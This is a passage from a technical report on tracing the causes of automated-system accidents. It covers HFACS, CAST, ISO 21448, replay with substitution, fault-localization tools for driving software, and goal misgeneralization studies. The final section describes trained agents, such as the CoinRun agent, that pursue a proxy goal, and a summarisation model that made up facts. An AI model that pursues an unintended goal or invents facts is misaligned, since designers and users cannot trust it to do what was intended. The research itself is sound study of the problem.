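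A causal chain can also lead from a perception error back to a design decision. In the mailing-list message *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019) quotes Ladkin's response to an Ars Technica article about the NTSB's then unreleased report on the Uber crash. Ladkin thought a competent search for hazards would have caught both the missing category for pedestrians away from crossings and the rule that restarted the path calculation whenever the label changed. Driscoll asked why the software needed so many categories, when an object either poses a collision hazard or does not. With only those two classes, the pedestrian's label might never have changed, in which case the software would have kept her motion history.

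### The four levels of HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels:

- *Unsafe acts* are the errors and violations of the people closest to the event.
- *Preconditions* include fatigue, poor communication and badly designed equipment.
- *Unsafe supervision* includes inadequate oversight and assigning people to unsuitable operations.
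- *Organizational influences* cover resources, climate and procedures.

Analysts usually apply HFACS to causes that an investigation has already found. This produces labels that a safety office can count across hundreds of accidents.

The unsafe acts include separate categories for perceptual errors and decision errors. These resemble, but do not match, the distinction between a wrong estimate and a wrong objective, because a pilot who makes a bad decision may have had the right goal. The categories also describe people, so if an automatic battery misclassifies an aircraft and fires without any human action, the unsafe acts level is empty. The closest category for the software's mistake is "technological environment", which is a precondition for a human act.

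### CAST and the controller's picture of the process

Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller can be a person, a program or a management team. It receives feedback about the process it controls and keeps a *process model*, its beliefs about the current state of that process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) separates these beliefs from the *control algorithm*, which determines the appropriate action given the beliefs. Leveson writes that accidents can occur when the algorithm is incorrect or when the process model does not match reality.

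A CAST analyst first identifies the hazard and the *safety constraints*, the limits on behaviour that should have prevented it. The analyst maps who controlled whom and sets out the events, then works up from the physical equipment through operators and managers, asking why each level failed to enforce its constraints. Finally, the analyst examines communication, changes over time and possible repairs. For each controller, the analyst documents its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context and the flaws in its process model, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare course slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*.

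Leveson applied the method to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators who were restarting a reactor increased the heat when it was already too high. They and the plant's designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used for warming, could not react with the catalyst. That was true when scientists tested it, but the catalyst's composition had since changed. This was a flaw in the process model. An automatic protection system also closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, and this trapped gas in the reactor and raised the pressure. The protection system worked as designed, so the fault was in its control rule.

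A flawed process model corresponds closely to a perception error, and a flawed constraint or control rule to a misspecified objective. The second match is imperfect because a control algorithm can also plan badly towards the right goal, which would be a capability failure. An analyst can separate misspecified objectives from capability failures using the four conditions for control that McCarthy lists: a goal, a way to act, feedback and a model of the process. The goal is the set of safety constraints that the controller must enforce, so the analyst can check it separately from how well the controller meets it.

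### Specification and performance in ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) instead distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from performance insufficiencies. An *insufficiency of specification* is a "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road triggers it. A *performance insufficiency* is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes in the same way. Either term also covers a system that cannot prevent or handle foreseeable misuse, such as a supervising driver falling asleep.

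This distinction separates what the designers asked for from what the equipment can do. Both kinds of insufficiency can affect either the estimate or the action, as the standard's own examples show:

| Part of the task | Insufficiency of specification | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the situation | The specification omits an uncommon road sign | Emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead |
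| Choosing or carrying out an action | The rule for following distance is incomplete | The car has limited computing power or limited actuation |

A misspecified objective belongs in the lower-left cell, so a finding of "insufficiency of specification" does not establish that the goal was wrong. An investigator also has to record which part of the task was affected. The standard supports this by giving separate guidance on insufficiencies in planning algorithms and in sensors and actuators.

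ISO 21448 excludes ordinary hardware and software faults, which fall under ISO 26262. In a car, a fault like the Tornado's failed transponder would come under ISO 26262, and a flaw like the Patriot battery's overly broad missile criteria would come under ISO 21448. ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists the current edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision, so these definitions may change.

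### The Tornado loss under HFACS and CAST

The table below applies HFACS and CAST to the Tornado loss. The CAST column follows McCarthy's analysis. The HFACS column is an illustrative coding based on the category names, and another coder might reasonably choose different categories.

| Factor | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Crew fired at a friendly aircraft | Unsafe act: decision error | Process model flaw: crew believed they were engaging a missile |
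| Crew relied on Mode 4 alone | Precondition: technological environment | Process model flaw: crew believed Mode 4 was enough to identify friends |
| Missile criteria were too broad | Precondition: technological environment | Inadequate control at the battery, its battalion and the combined headquarters |
| Battery operated without a data link | Supervision: planned inappropriate operations | Inadequate control: battalion allowed it |
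| Crew were trained to trust the system | Organization: organizational process | Inadequate training by the battalion |
| Tornado's IFF failed without a warning | Precondition: technological environment | Inadequate feedback: aircrew believed the IFF was working |
| Rules allowed firing in self-defence | Organization: organizational process | Context for the crew's decision |

The methods differ most clearly in the first row. "Perceptual error" is a poor fit because the crew correctly read a screen that showed wrong information. "Decision error" implies that they chose badly, although they followed their rules and training. An analyst using CAST instead records what the crew believed and looks for why they believed it.

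The methods also lead to different repairs for the missile criteria. HFACS classifies the criteria as part of the crew's environment, a label that doesn't identify who could have changed them. McCarthy found that the battalion could have sent narrower criteria over the radio relay and that the crew could have entered them by hand. The ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft, about 4,000 to one according to a Defense Science Board figure McCarthy cites, was a good reason to do so.

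CAST gives analysts a place to record a bad rule, but they might not use it. The RAF board, which used neither method, counted the rules of engagement among the causes. McCarthy's thesis lists those rules only as context, and none of its recommendations would change them.

McCarthy also treats Patriot's software as part of the physical system and gives only people and organisations a process model. For a battery that fires automatically, the analyst would have to treat the software as a controller. The software's label of "missile" would then be the flaw in its process model, and the analyst would examine its firing rule separately.

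### How often analysts agree

A classification is of little use if analysts label the same accident differently. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people trained in HFACS to sort 95 causal factors from real accident reports. Agreement averaged 84.8 per cent on the four levels and 68.7 per cent on the 19 categories.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected from chance:

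α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the convention Ergai used, 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is tentatively reliable. The levels scored 0.79 and the categories 0.67. Perceptual error scored 0.72, but decision error scored 0.46, the lowest of all 19 categories. Coders could recognise a described perceptual error fairly well, but often disagreed about what counted as a bad decision. For one factor, 58 per cent of coders chose perceptual error, which places the fault with the person, and 26 per cent chose technological environment, which places it with the equipment. Ergai noted that this factor combined more than one cause, as many real findings do.

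O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, set coders a harder task than classifying causes already identified for them. As a graded assignment, 123 US naval aviators each read an account of one of two real accidents and chose from 147 detailed codes in the US military's version of HFACS. Two experts had agreed on 21 codes for the first accident and 26 for the second. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on only 6 of the 21 and 9 of the 26. In the first accident, the experts found that someone had misread or misinterpreted an instrument, but only 15.5 per cent of the aviators selected that code.

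The aviators agreed much more on which codes did not apply than on which did. Nearly everyone can rule out most of the 147 codes, so averaging agreement over all of them would make agreement on the actual causes look higher than it was.

The gap between the two studies probably reflects the task, the number of codes and the training, since the aviators had only two hours of practice with the scheme. In a reply to a letter from Burnham (2017), researchers who had reviewed HFACS studies criticized earlier work that used untrained coders or required coders to identify causes before classifying them. The second criticism is fair if a study is meant to test only the categories, but an investigator of a new incident has to both identify and classify causes. O'Connor's results are therefore the better guide to how far two investigators might differ, at least if they have little training and a long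 list of codes.

Neither study tested CAST, and Leveson writes that scientific evaluation of the newer methods is only beginning. It is therefore unclear whether two CAST analysts would usually agree on which controller had a flawed model and which had a flawed rule.

### Whether to look for a root cause

Leveson's main complaint is that most accident reports label what the software and people did as "failures" and stop there. The MIT slides call this "root cause seduction". Finding a single cause gives investigators an illusion of control, and they usually settle on operator error or a technical failure. The organisation then fixes that symptom and has the same accident again.

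The slides illustrate the alternative with Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short for the aircraft, and nothing on the aircraft had failed. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot who analysed the crash with CAST, looked beyond the crew's mistaken belief that they were on the right runway and found faults in the arrangements that should have corrected it. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but the airline did not include it in the flight's papers. Comair also had no procedure for checking the compass heading against the runway.

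Dekker (2017) goes further in *The Field Guide* and denies that root or primary causes exist. Dekker holds that an accident has multiple factors, each necessary and only jointly sufficient. This is not true of every accident. The missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference to the Tornado, and in the battery with two faults, neither fault was necessary on its own.

Even when every factor was necessary for an accident, engineers and courts still have to rank them. Engineers with limited time must choose what to repair first, and a court needs more than a list of eight contributing factors to decide who pays. The statement in the MIT slides that "blame is for the courts" is a partial concession of this point.

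Engineers can rank repairs by how much future harm each would prevent and at what cost. The Tornado's new cockpit warning protects Tornados whose IFF fails. Narrower missile criteria would protect any friendly aircraft that makes a similar descent, regardless of why its transponder isn't responding. The narrower criteria therefore deserve a higher rank, even though a working IFF would also have prevented the accident. Liability depends on other questions, such as who failed in a duty to act. US law partly separates ranking repairs from assigning liability by barring NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

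Every investigation also has to stop somewhere. McCarthy's analysis identifies poor communication with the air command, despite liaison staff at both commands, as a "root cause" of the land command's failures. It stops there because, as McCarthy notes, the official reports do not explain why communication broke down. Because McCarthy noted this gap, a later investigator would know which question to take up next.

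## Replaying an incident with one part corrected

An analyst drawing a Why-Because graph has to judge whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. If software caused the harm, investigators can often test this by rerunning the software. Uber did so after the Tempe crash, but changed too many things at once to show which one mattered. *Replay with substitution* means rerunning a recorded incident with one part corrected and everything else left as it was.

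*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses the Tempe crash to show what such a replay could settle. The car's record of a wrong predicted path does not by itself show whether the prediction software made the error or received a wrong label, or whether the planner could have handled someone crossing there at all. Rerunning the scene with correct labels, and then with correct paths, would help separate these possibilities. It would also get around the limits on inferring goals from behaviour alone, because the investigator changes parts of the system directly.

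### The procedure

1. Restore the recorded inputs and the exact software version and settings that were in use.
2. Rerun the incident unchanged, many times, and confirm that the harm recurs.
3. Replace the system's estimate with the true state of the world, and rerun.
4. Put the system's own estimate back, replace its objective with the one the designers intended, and rerun.
5. Make both corrections together, and rerun.

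Steps 2 to 5 each produce a harm rate, the share of runs that end in harm. Each step needs more than one run because reruns differ. When Wan and colleagues ran the same simulated scenario twice, the planning software ran at slightly different times and positions, so no message in one run had an exact counterpart in the other. If the unchanged replay rarely reproduces the harm, it may lack something that mattered in the incident, such as a delay between two computers, and the corrected replays will be hard to interpret.

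The simplest replay feeds the recorded sensor data back to the software. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from closed-loop testing, in which the car's actions affect what its sensors detect next. This kind of replay can show whether the corrected software would have told the car to brake, but not whether the car would have stopped in time, because the recorded data still shows the car approaching at its original speed. To measure a harm rate, investigators usually have to rebuild the scene in a simulator.

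The true state in step 3 should include only what the sensors could have detected. A simulator holds the position of every pedestrian, including one hidden behind a parked van, and a car with that information would avoid crashes that no detector could have prevented.

Uncertain evidence causes a similar problem. The invented air-defence battery with the 1 per cent rule correctly estimated a 4 per cent chance that a friendly aircraft was a missile. If an investigator substitutes the truth, that chance falls to zero and the battery holds fire, which wrongly suggests that the radar was at fault. The investigator should therefore also run a replay with the best estimate that the evidence supported. Here that estimate is still 4 per cent, so the battery still fires, which shows that the fault is in the rule.

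### Two worked cases

In the first hypothetical case, an automated car approaches a pedestrian at night. The sensor data support a 0.9 chance that she is about to enter its lane, but a faulty estimator outputs about 0.2. The designers wanted the planner to brake when the estimate exceeds 0.1, but someone set the threshold to 0.5 by mistake.

In the second, a pedestrian steps into the road in daylight. The car detects her but places her half a metre too far away. The planner then brakes gently, because a rule limits braking for passengers' comfort. The designers wanted to lift the limit in emergencies, but the rule they wrote has no such exception.

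| Replay | Harm rate, first case | Harm rate, second case |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 94% | 94% |
| True perception | 4% | 91% |
| Intended objective | 6% | 5% |
| Both corrected | 1% | 3% |

All these rates are invented. In the second case, the fault is in the objective, because perfect perception saves the pedestrian in only 3 more runs out of 100, while lifting the braking limit saves her in 89 more. In the first case, either correction prevents most of the harm, because an accurate estimate would exceed even the wrong threshold of 0.5, and the faulty estimate of 0.2 would exceed the intended threshold of 0.1.

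It is tempting to turn these rates into shares of blame, but the share depends on which correction comes first. In the first case, correcting perception first removes 90 points of harm, and correcting the objective then removes 3 more. In the opposite order, the objective removes 88 points and perception removes 5. Game theorists would average over the two orders, which gives what they call the Shapley value:

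Perception: (90 + 5) / 2 = 47.5 points

Objective: (88 + 3) / 2 = 45.5 points

The two shares add up to 93 points, which is the whole drop from 94 to 1 per cent. The same calculation for the second case attributes 2.5 points to perception and 88.5 to the objective.

The even split in the first case is a convention. Of the 93 points, 5 disappear only if investigators correct perception, 3 only if they correct the objective, and 85 if they correct either one. The replays establish those three figures, but no further replay could show how to divide the 85 points between the two corrections, because either is enough to remove them. Averaging divides them equally. From the same evidence, an investigator who assigned them all to perception would report 90 and 3, and one who assigned them all to the objective would report 5 and 88.

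In the second case only 1 point is shared, so the choice of convention hardly matters. Perception gets 2 or 3 points and the objective gets 88 or 89.

In the first case, perception's share is larger by 2 points, which is the gap between harm rates of 4 and 6 per cent. With 100 runs of each replay, chance would typically shift that gap by about 3 points, so the larger share doesn't mean that perception was slightly more to blame.

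### Perception errors that change the plan

Most perception errors do no harm, so an investigator who searches a recording for mistakes will find many that had nothing to do with the crash. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for generating tests that target one chosen part of a car's driving software, gives the example of a car that fails to detect a distant vehicle that would not have affected its route.

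Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, define a perception error as *safety-relevant* if and only if it changes the safety decision of the planner. The error must either cause an emergency manoeuvre that was unnecessary or prevent one that was required. For a car following another vehicle, they turn the second condition into a test on three distances:

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

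If the required distance is 50 metres and the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, the car should brake. If the software estimates the distance at 60 metres, the error is safety-relevant because the car carries on. If it estimates 45 metres, it is still wrong, but the car brakes anyway. An object that the software misses altogether counts as infinitely far away.

This definition assumes that the planner's rule is sound. Oboril and colleagues take the required distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for careful driving, and they set planning errors aside because they argue that such rules can deal with them. An incident investigator can't assume the rule is sound. Suppose the designers wanted a required distance of 50 metres but the deployed rule says 30. The vehicle ahead is still 40 metres away and the software still puts it at 60. Both distances exceed 30, so the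 error does not change the plan and does not meet the definition. If the rule is corrected to 50 metres, the same error becomes dangerous, because the vehicle is too close but the software places it beyond the required distance.

### When two faults each suffice

The but-for test fails on the following-distance example, as it did on the battery with a faulty estimator and a wrong threshold in the previous section. If only the perception is corrected, the car still does not brake, because the true distance of 40 is more than the threshold of 30 in use. Correcting only the rule does not make it brake either, because the perceived distance of 60 is more than the intended threshold of 50.

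Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this kind of puzzle for decades. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a modified version of a definition by Halpern and Pearl. It allows several facts together to be a cause. A set of facts X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The facts in X and the outcome all actually occurred.
- Changing X to some specified alternative would have prevented the outcome, if certain other factors had stayed at the values they actually had. The set of factors held fixed in this way can be empty.
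- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

In the following-distance example, the perceived distance of 60 metres and the required distance of 30 metres are together a cause of the failure to brake. The car brakes if both are corrected, to 40 and 50 metres respectively, but not if only one is. Each fault is therefore *part of a cause*, so both belong in the findings and need repair.

Averaged shares of blame would hide this. In an ideal version of the first worked case, the harm rate is 100 per cent as deployed and zero after any correction. In the following-distance example, the rate stays at 100 per cent until someone corrects both faults. The average gives each fault 50 points in both cases, but repairing only one fault would prevent the harm in the first case and not reduce it in the second. A report should therefore print all four harm rates and not just the shares.

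The second condition of the definition also deals with backups. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to attack, killing everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing fails the but-for test. But the rebels did not attack, and if the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees survive, so the bombing counts as a cause. The same problem could arise in a replay if a corrected battery held fire and a second battery, which did not fire in the actual incident, shot the aircraft down instead. The investigator should keep the second battery from firing when looking for the cause of the actual launch, but let it fire when judging whether the repair would have saved the aircraft.

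Beckers and colleagues state the definition for models in which the same conditions always lead to the same outcome. Replays instead give the rate at which the incident recurs, so an investigator also has to say how large a fall in that rate counts as prevention. A fall from 94 to 4 per cent leaves little room for argument, but a fall to 60 per cent would be open to dispute.

### Tools that locate the cause automatically

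Companies simulate far more crashes than engineers can study by hand. Since 2024, researchers have published several tools that search for the cause of a crash. Most of these tools work on Apollo, Baidu's modular, open-source driving software.

The method of Wan and colleagues is the closest to replay with substitution. Their simulator holds the true position and future path of every object, so it can supply perfect outputs for perception, prediction and localization (the car's estimate of its own position). For control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. There is no perfect planner to substitute, so the method first tests the planner by idealizing every other module at once. If the car still crashes, the planner is at fault. Otherwise, the method idealizes the other modules one at a time until the crash disappears, then searches for the last message that, if corrected, would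 have prevented the crash.

That order of work can leave faults unexamined. In the first worked case, perfect perception prevents the crash, so engineers using the method would clear the planner without examining its threshold. In the following-distance example, perfect perception does not help, so they would blame the planner and miss the wrong distance. Even when they are right to blame the planner, they still have to find out whether it had the wrong objective or pursued the right one badly.

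*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses a recording of the incident without rerunning anything. The tool cuts the recording down to the relevant seconds and compares the paths the car predicted for other vehicles with the paths they took. If the prediction was wrong, the tool attributes the incident to prediction. If the prediction was right, it goes on to examine the car's decisions, then its planned speed, and finally whether the car followed its plan. When prediction and planning were both at fault, this order favours prediction as the explanation.

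*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the scene first and then the software's settings. In one of its simulated accidents, a car stopped in a roundabout because a red truck looked a little like a red traffic light. The software estimated the probability that it should brake at about 0.2, which was above its threshold of 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop. As in the first worked case, the estimate and the threshold caused harm only in combination.

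Two more recent tools build on this work. *ADSDx* (2025), from Fudan and ShanghaiTech universities, diagnoses accidents by substituting ground truth and rerunning the simulation, according to *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The latter paper's own tool, HINT, uses language models instead of repeated simulation. The models propose which module failed, check each proposal against the recording, and try to tell the original fault from its knock-on effects. They then search the faulty module's code for the function responsible.

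| Tool | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,206 accidents from injected faults | Correct for 96.44% of prediction faults and 85.73% of planning faults |
| Feng and colleagues | 144 simulated accidents of 12 types | Found the responsible setting for 10 types |
| Wan and colleagues | Real bugs and injected faults | 100% correct on the module, over 98% on the message |
| Zheng and colleagues | 63 injected faults and 9 real bugs | Correct module for 88.9% of the real bugs |

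These percentages are not comparable, because each group used its own test cases and defined success differently. HINT's 88.9 per cent is eight bugs out of nine. Zheng's group, however, ran Sun and colleagues' tool on its own test cases and found HINT clearly more accurate, partly because the older tool handles collisions much better than broken traffic rules or unfinished journeys.

The tests also leave out much of what an incident investigator needs. HINT assumes that one module is mainly at fault, so it doesn't apply to the first worked case. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues injected faults into the perception module. Wrong predictions count as perception errors in this report, so their results are relevant to separating estimates from decisions, but they don't show that either tool would recognise a missed or mislabelled pedestrian.

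Feng and colleagues' two unsolved types of accident also show that a search through existing settings cannot find a fix that requires a new feature. In one type, other vehicles hit the car from the side or behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered off the road. The software lacked the features needed to prevent these accidents, whatever its settings.

### What a simulator can get wrong

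None of these four sets of results comes from crashes on real roads. Feng and colleagues explain that companies keep their accident data private and that physical experiments cost too much, and argue that modern simulators are close enough to reality.

A simulator that reproduces the original harm may still get the corrected runs wrong. Suppose the pedestrian in the second worked case steps out 16 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. If the car brakes at once at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 14 metres and misses her. If a wet road limits braking to 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19 metres and hits her. The verdict on the braking limit depends on the simulated tyre grip, but the unchanged replay would not expose a mistake in that figure because the deployed software never braked hard enough to test it. Investigators need separate evidence,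 such as braking tests on the same road, for anything that matters only in the corrected runs.

Other road users are harder to simulate. In Wan and colleagues' scenarios, each of them follows a fixed series of positions whatever the car does. A real pedestrian might stop on seeing a car slow down, or hurry across. A driver behind might brake as well, whereas the simulated one drives into the back of the corrected car. An investigator can run each replay under several assumptions about these reactions and report the range of results. If the intended objective cuts the harm rate from 94 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, the finding holds under all the assumptions tested, but a range of 5 to 70 per cent would mean that the result depends mostly on which assumption is chosen.

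The problem grows with the time between the correction and the harm, so it helps to make the correction as late as possible. Wan and colleagues find a late point for it by searching for the last message that could have prevented the crash. Feng and colleagues require the altered car to follow its original path until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, a correction that kept the car from ever setting off would count as successful. Air-defence replays are easier in this respect because a friendly crew unaware of the battery will fly the same path until the battery launches a missile.

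### Disagreement about the intended objective

The simulator can supply a pedestrian's true position, but people have to decide what the intended objective was, and they may disagree. After the Tempe crash, an investigator could have replaced Uber's one-second braking delay with immediate braking, or added a warning to the operator at the start of the delay. Uber had chosen the delay to avoid false alarms, so it could have argued that the deployed rule was the intended one and that step 4 had nothing to correct.

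Investigators should not settle this by picking whichever setting prevents the harm. Feng and colleagues' tool looks for the smallest such change, which is useful for finding settings worth examining. In one type of accident, a car stopped for a traffic light that faced another road, and the tool prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The changed settings passed a regression test of 200 slightly altered scenarios. But it is hard to believe that anyone wanted a car to be 90 per cent sure of a red light or hazard before braking, so the accident is better described as the car misreading which road the light was for.

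Design documents written before the incident are a safer source. HINT uses them to reconstruct what each part of the software was meant to do, without looking at the code, and then checks the code for mismatches. This can catch a mistyped threshold. It is less likely to catch a bad threshold that the designers wrote into the specification, because the code matches the documents. Where the documents are too vague to compare with the code, HINT may also infer a numerical limit from the failure. That limit may help an engineer find a bug, but using it as evidence of what the designers intended is circular, because HINT infers a limit that the failed run breaks.

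Beckers and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default outcome, and they treat a similar disagreement, over which default to use, as legitimate. In their example, a patient dies after a diagnostic system overlooks an operable tumour. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes of the same policy. The equivalent for a replay is to run every objective that a party seriously defends and publish the harm rate for each. The parties may still disagree about which objective was right, but they would no longer need to argue about what would have happened under each.

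Courts can sometimes avoid the question of intention. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a test, used mainly in the United States, under which a product may be defective if a reasonable alternative design could have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. Replaying the incident with a different objective gives direct evidence of whether that alternative would have worked. But victims rarely have the software, simulator or expertise to run a replay. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect that even an expert with the company's documentation, training data and logs would struggle to prove what caused the damage.

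### Networks with nowhere to insert the truth

All of these substitutions need a point where one part of the system passes its estimate to another, and an end-to-end driving network has no such point. Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their survey of 15 studies, partly because many debugging techniques need access to internal modules. Zheng and colleagues say that end-to-end systems are a different setting from the one they built HINT for. Feng and colleagues say that with an end-to-end network, their tool could still identify the object that set off the accident, but not the faulty module or setting.

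Investigators can still change the scene, much as researchers edit the prompt or files of a language-model agent. They might replay the first worked case in daylight, or with the pedestrian in a reflective coat. If the car then brakes, visibility made a difference, which suggests a perception error. This is weaker evidence than a replay with a substituted estimate, because the new images could affect every part of the network's computation. For example, the network might have recognised the pedestrian in the dark too, but learned from human drivers to brake sooner for people in reflective coats.

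## Learned controllers that pursue the wrong goal

The best evidence that a learned controller can pursue the wrong goal comes from agents trained to collect a coin or reach a piece of cheese in a video game. Investigators cannot insert a corrected estimate into an end-to-end network, but researchers have rearranged these games, retrained the agents and examined their networks' internal activity. Even with these methods, it is hard to rule out that an agent misread the scene.

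### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play from the screen image, using 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

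The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of a goal without an estimate of how often the same success would happen by accident.

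Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin displaced in some of the training levels. Displacing it in 2 per cent of them greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and displacing it more often reduced this further. The original levels varied widely in layout, but they never required the agent to choose between the coin and the right-hand end.

Research on goal misgeneralization starts from this paper, which formally defined the problem and first demonstrated it. People had discussed the problem informally since at least 2016. An early version of the paper called it "objective robustness failure", and Rohin Shah proposed the current name.

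### How the formal definition works

The definition depends on whether the agent's behaviour still looks aimed at something. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and moves in one test. The agent may be pursuing some reward R, or it may be what Langosco and colleagues call a *device*, which responds to its inputs by a fixed rule without pursuing anything. Averaging over many possible rewards and many possible devices gives two probabilities for the same trajectory:

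p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the weight that each reward or device has before anyone sees the trajectory. A system that earns little reward in new conditions shows goal misgeneralization if p_agt exceeds p_dev on average, and a capability failure if p_dev is larger.

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a small grid, using two sets of paths that they had generated by rule to be clear examples. Paths in the first set led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced them. Paths in the second set wandered at random until they met a memorised route, and the probability was 0.0674. The check did not test trained networks. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large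 environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

A more serious gap for incident work is that the definition separates aimed behaviour from aimless behaviour, but not a wrong goal from a consistent wrong belief. Suppose an agent seeks the true goal but mistakenly believes the goal is still in its old place. It will take the same efficient path as an agent that seeks the old place for its own sake, and both will count as goal misgeneralization under the definition.

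The paper offers a simple way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward. An agent exploiting a bad reward function scores well on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. An investigator who has the original reward function can use it to score the agent's behaviour in the incident. If the trained air-defence controller loses points for shooting down the friendly aircraft, its designers had at least penalized that act.

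### Seeking the coin or going right

Langosco and colleagues describe the failure in two ways. In their introduction, they suggest that an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which would be a perception error. They conclude from their experiments that the agent had learned to move right. Better recognition would fix an agent that seeks coins but recognises them only beside a wall, but an agent that seeks the right-hand end would still run past the coin.

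Some critics think the word "goal" adds nothing here. If every husky in an image classifier's training photographs stands on snow, the classifier may learn to detect snow and then fail on a husky standing on grass. People would say that it had learned the wrong concept of a husky, not that it had the goal of finding snow. On this view, the CoinRun agent likewise learned the wrong concept of what earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues accept that the two problems are similar, since in both a model relies on a feature that predicted the right answer only in training.

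Defenders of the term reply that the coin agent does more than mislabel something. In levels it has never seen, it makes a long series of moves that have little in common except where they lead. An observer who knows that it heads right can predict that it will jump a new obstacle and dodge a new monster. Shah and colleagues used this standard to choose their examples. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online discussion of their paper, they suspected that a language model trained to summarise news might learn to value stating facts, and so invent some when summarising essays that had none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but they left the case out because it seemed to do "weird stuff" instead of competently pursuing a goal.

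That reply justifies the word "goal" for the coin agent, but what an agent competently pursues can still depend on a quirk of perception. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined how such preferences vary between training runs. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on green will not detect a red line as a goal, but one that relies on red may. The study found that agents' choices between a red and a green line were clearly correlated with their choices between the gem and the red line, so the apparent preference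 about shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

### Tests that could decide

One test is to separate the suspected proxy from the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Researchers can also check whether the network represents the object at all, and then alter that representation to see whether the agent's behaviour follows. The second and third tests matter because three explanations all predict that the agent will run past a displaced coin:

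| Explanation | Does the network represent a displaced coin? | Effect of making it represent a coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It seeks the coin but does not recognise it | No | It heads for that place |
| It recognises the coin but seeks the right-hand end | Yes | None |
| It has no concept of a coin | No | None, as nothing in the network uses the information |

Tests that separate a proxy from the goal can also help identify which proxy the agent learned. In training, going right and going to the wall led to the same place, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This counts against the idea that the agent had mistaken the wall for the coin, because it would then have stayed at the wall.

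The same experiment revealed a second proxy inside the system. During training, one part of the network (the *actor*) chose moves and another (the *critic*) estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The actor still moved the agent past the wall. An investigator who read the critic's output as the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

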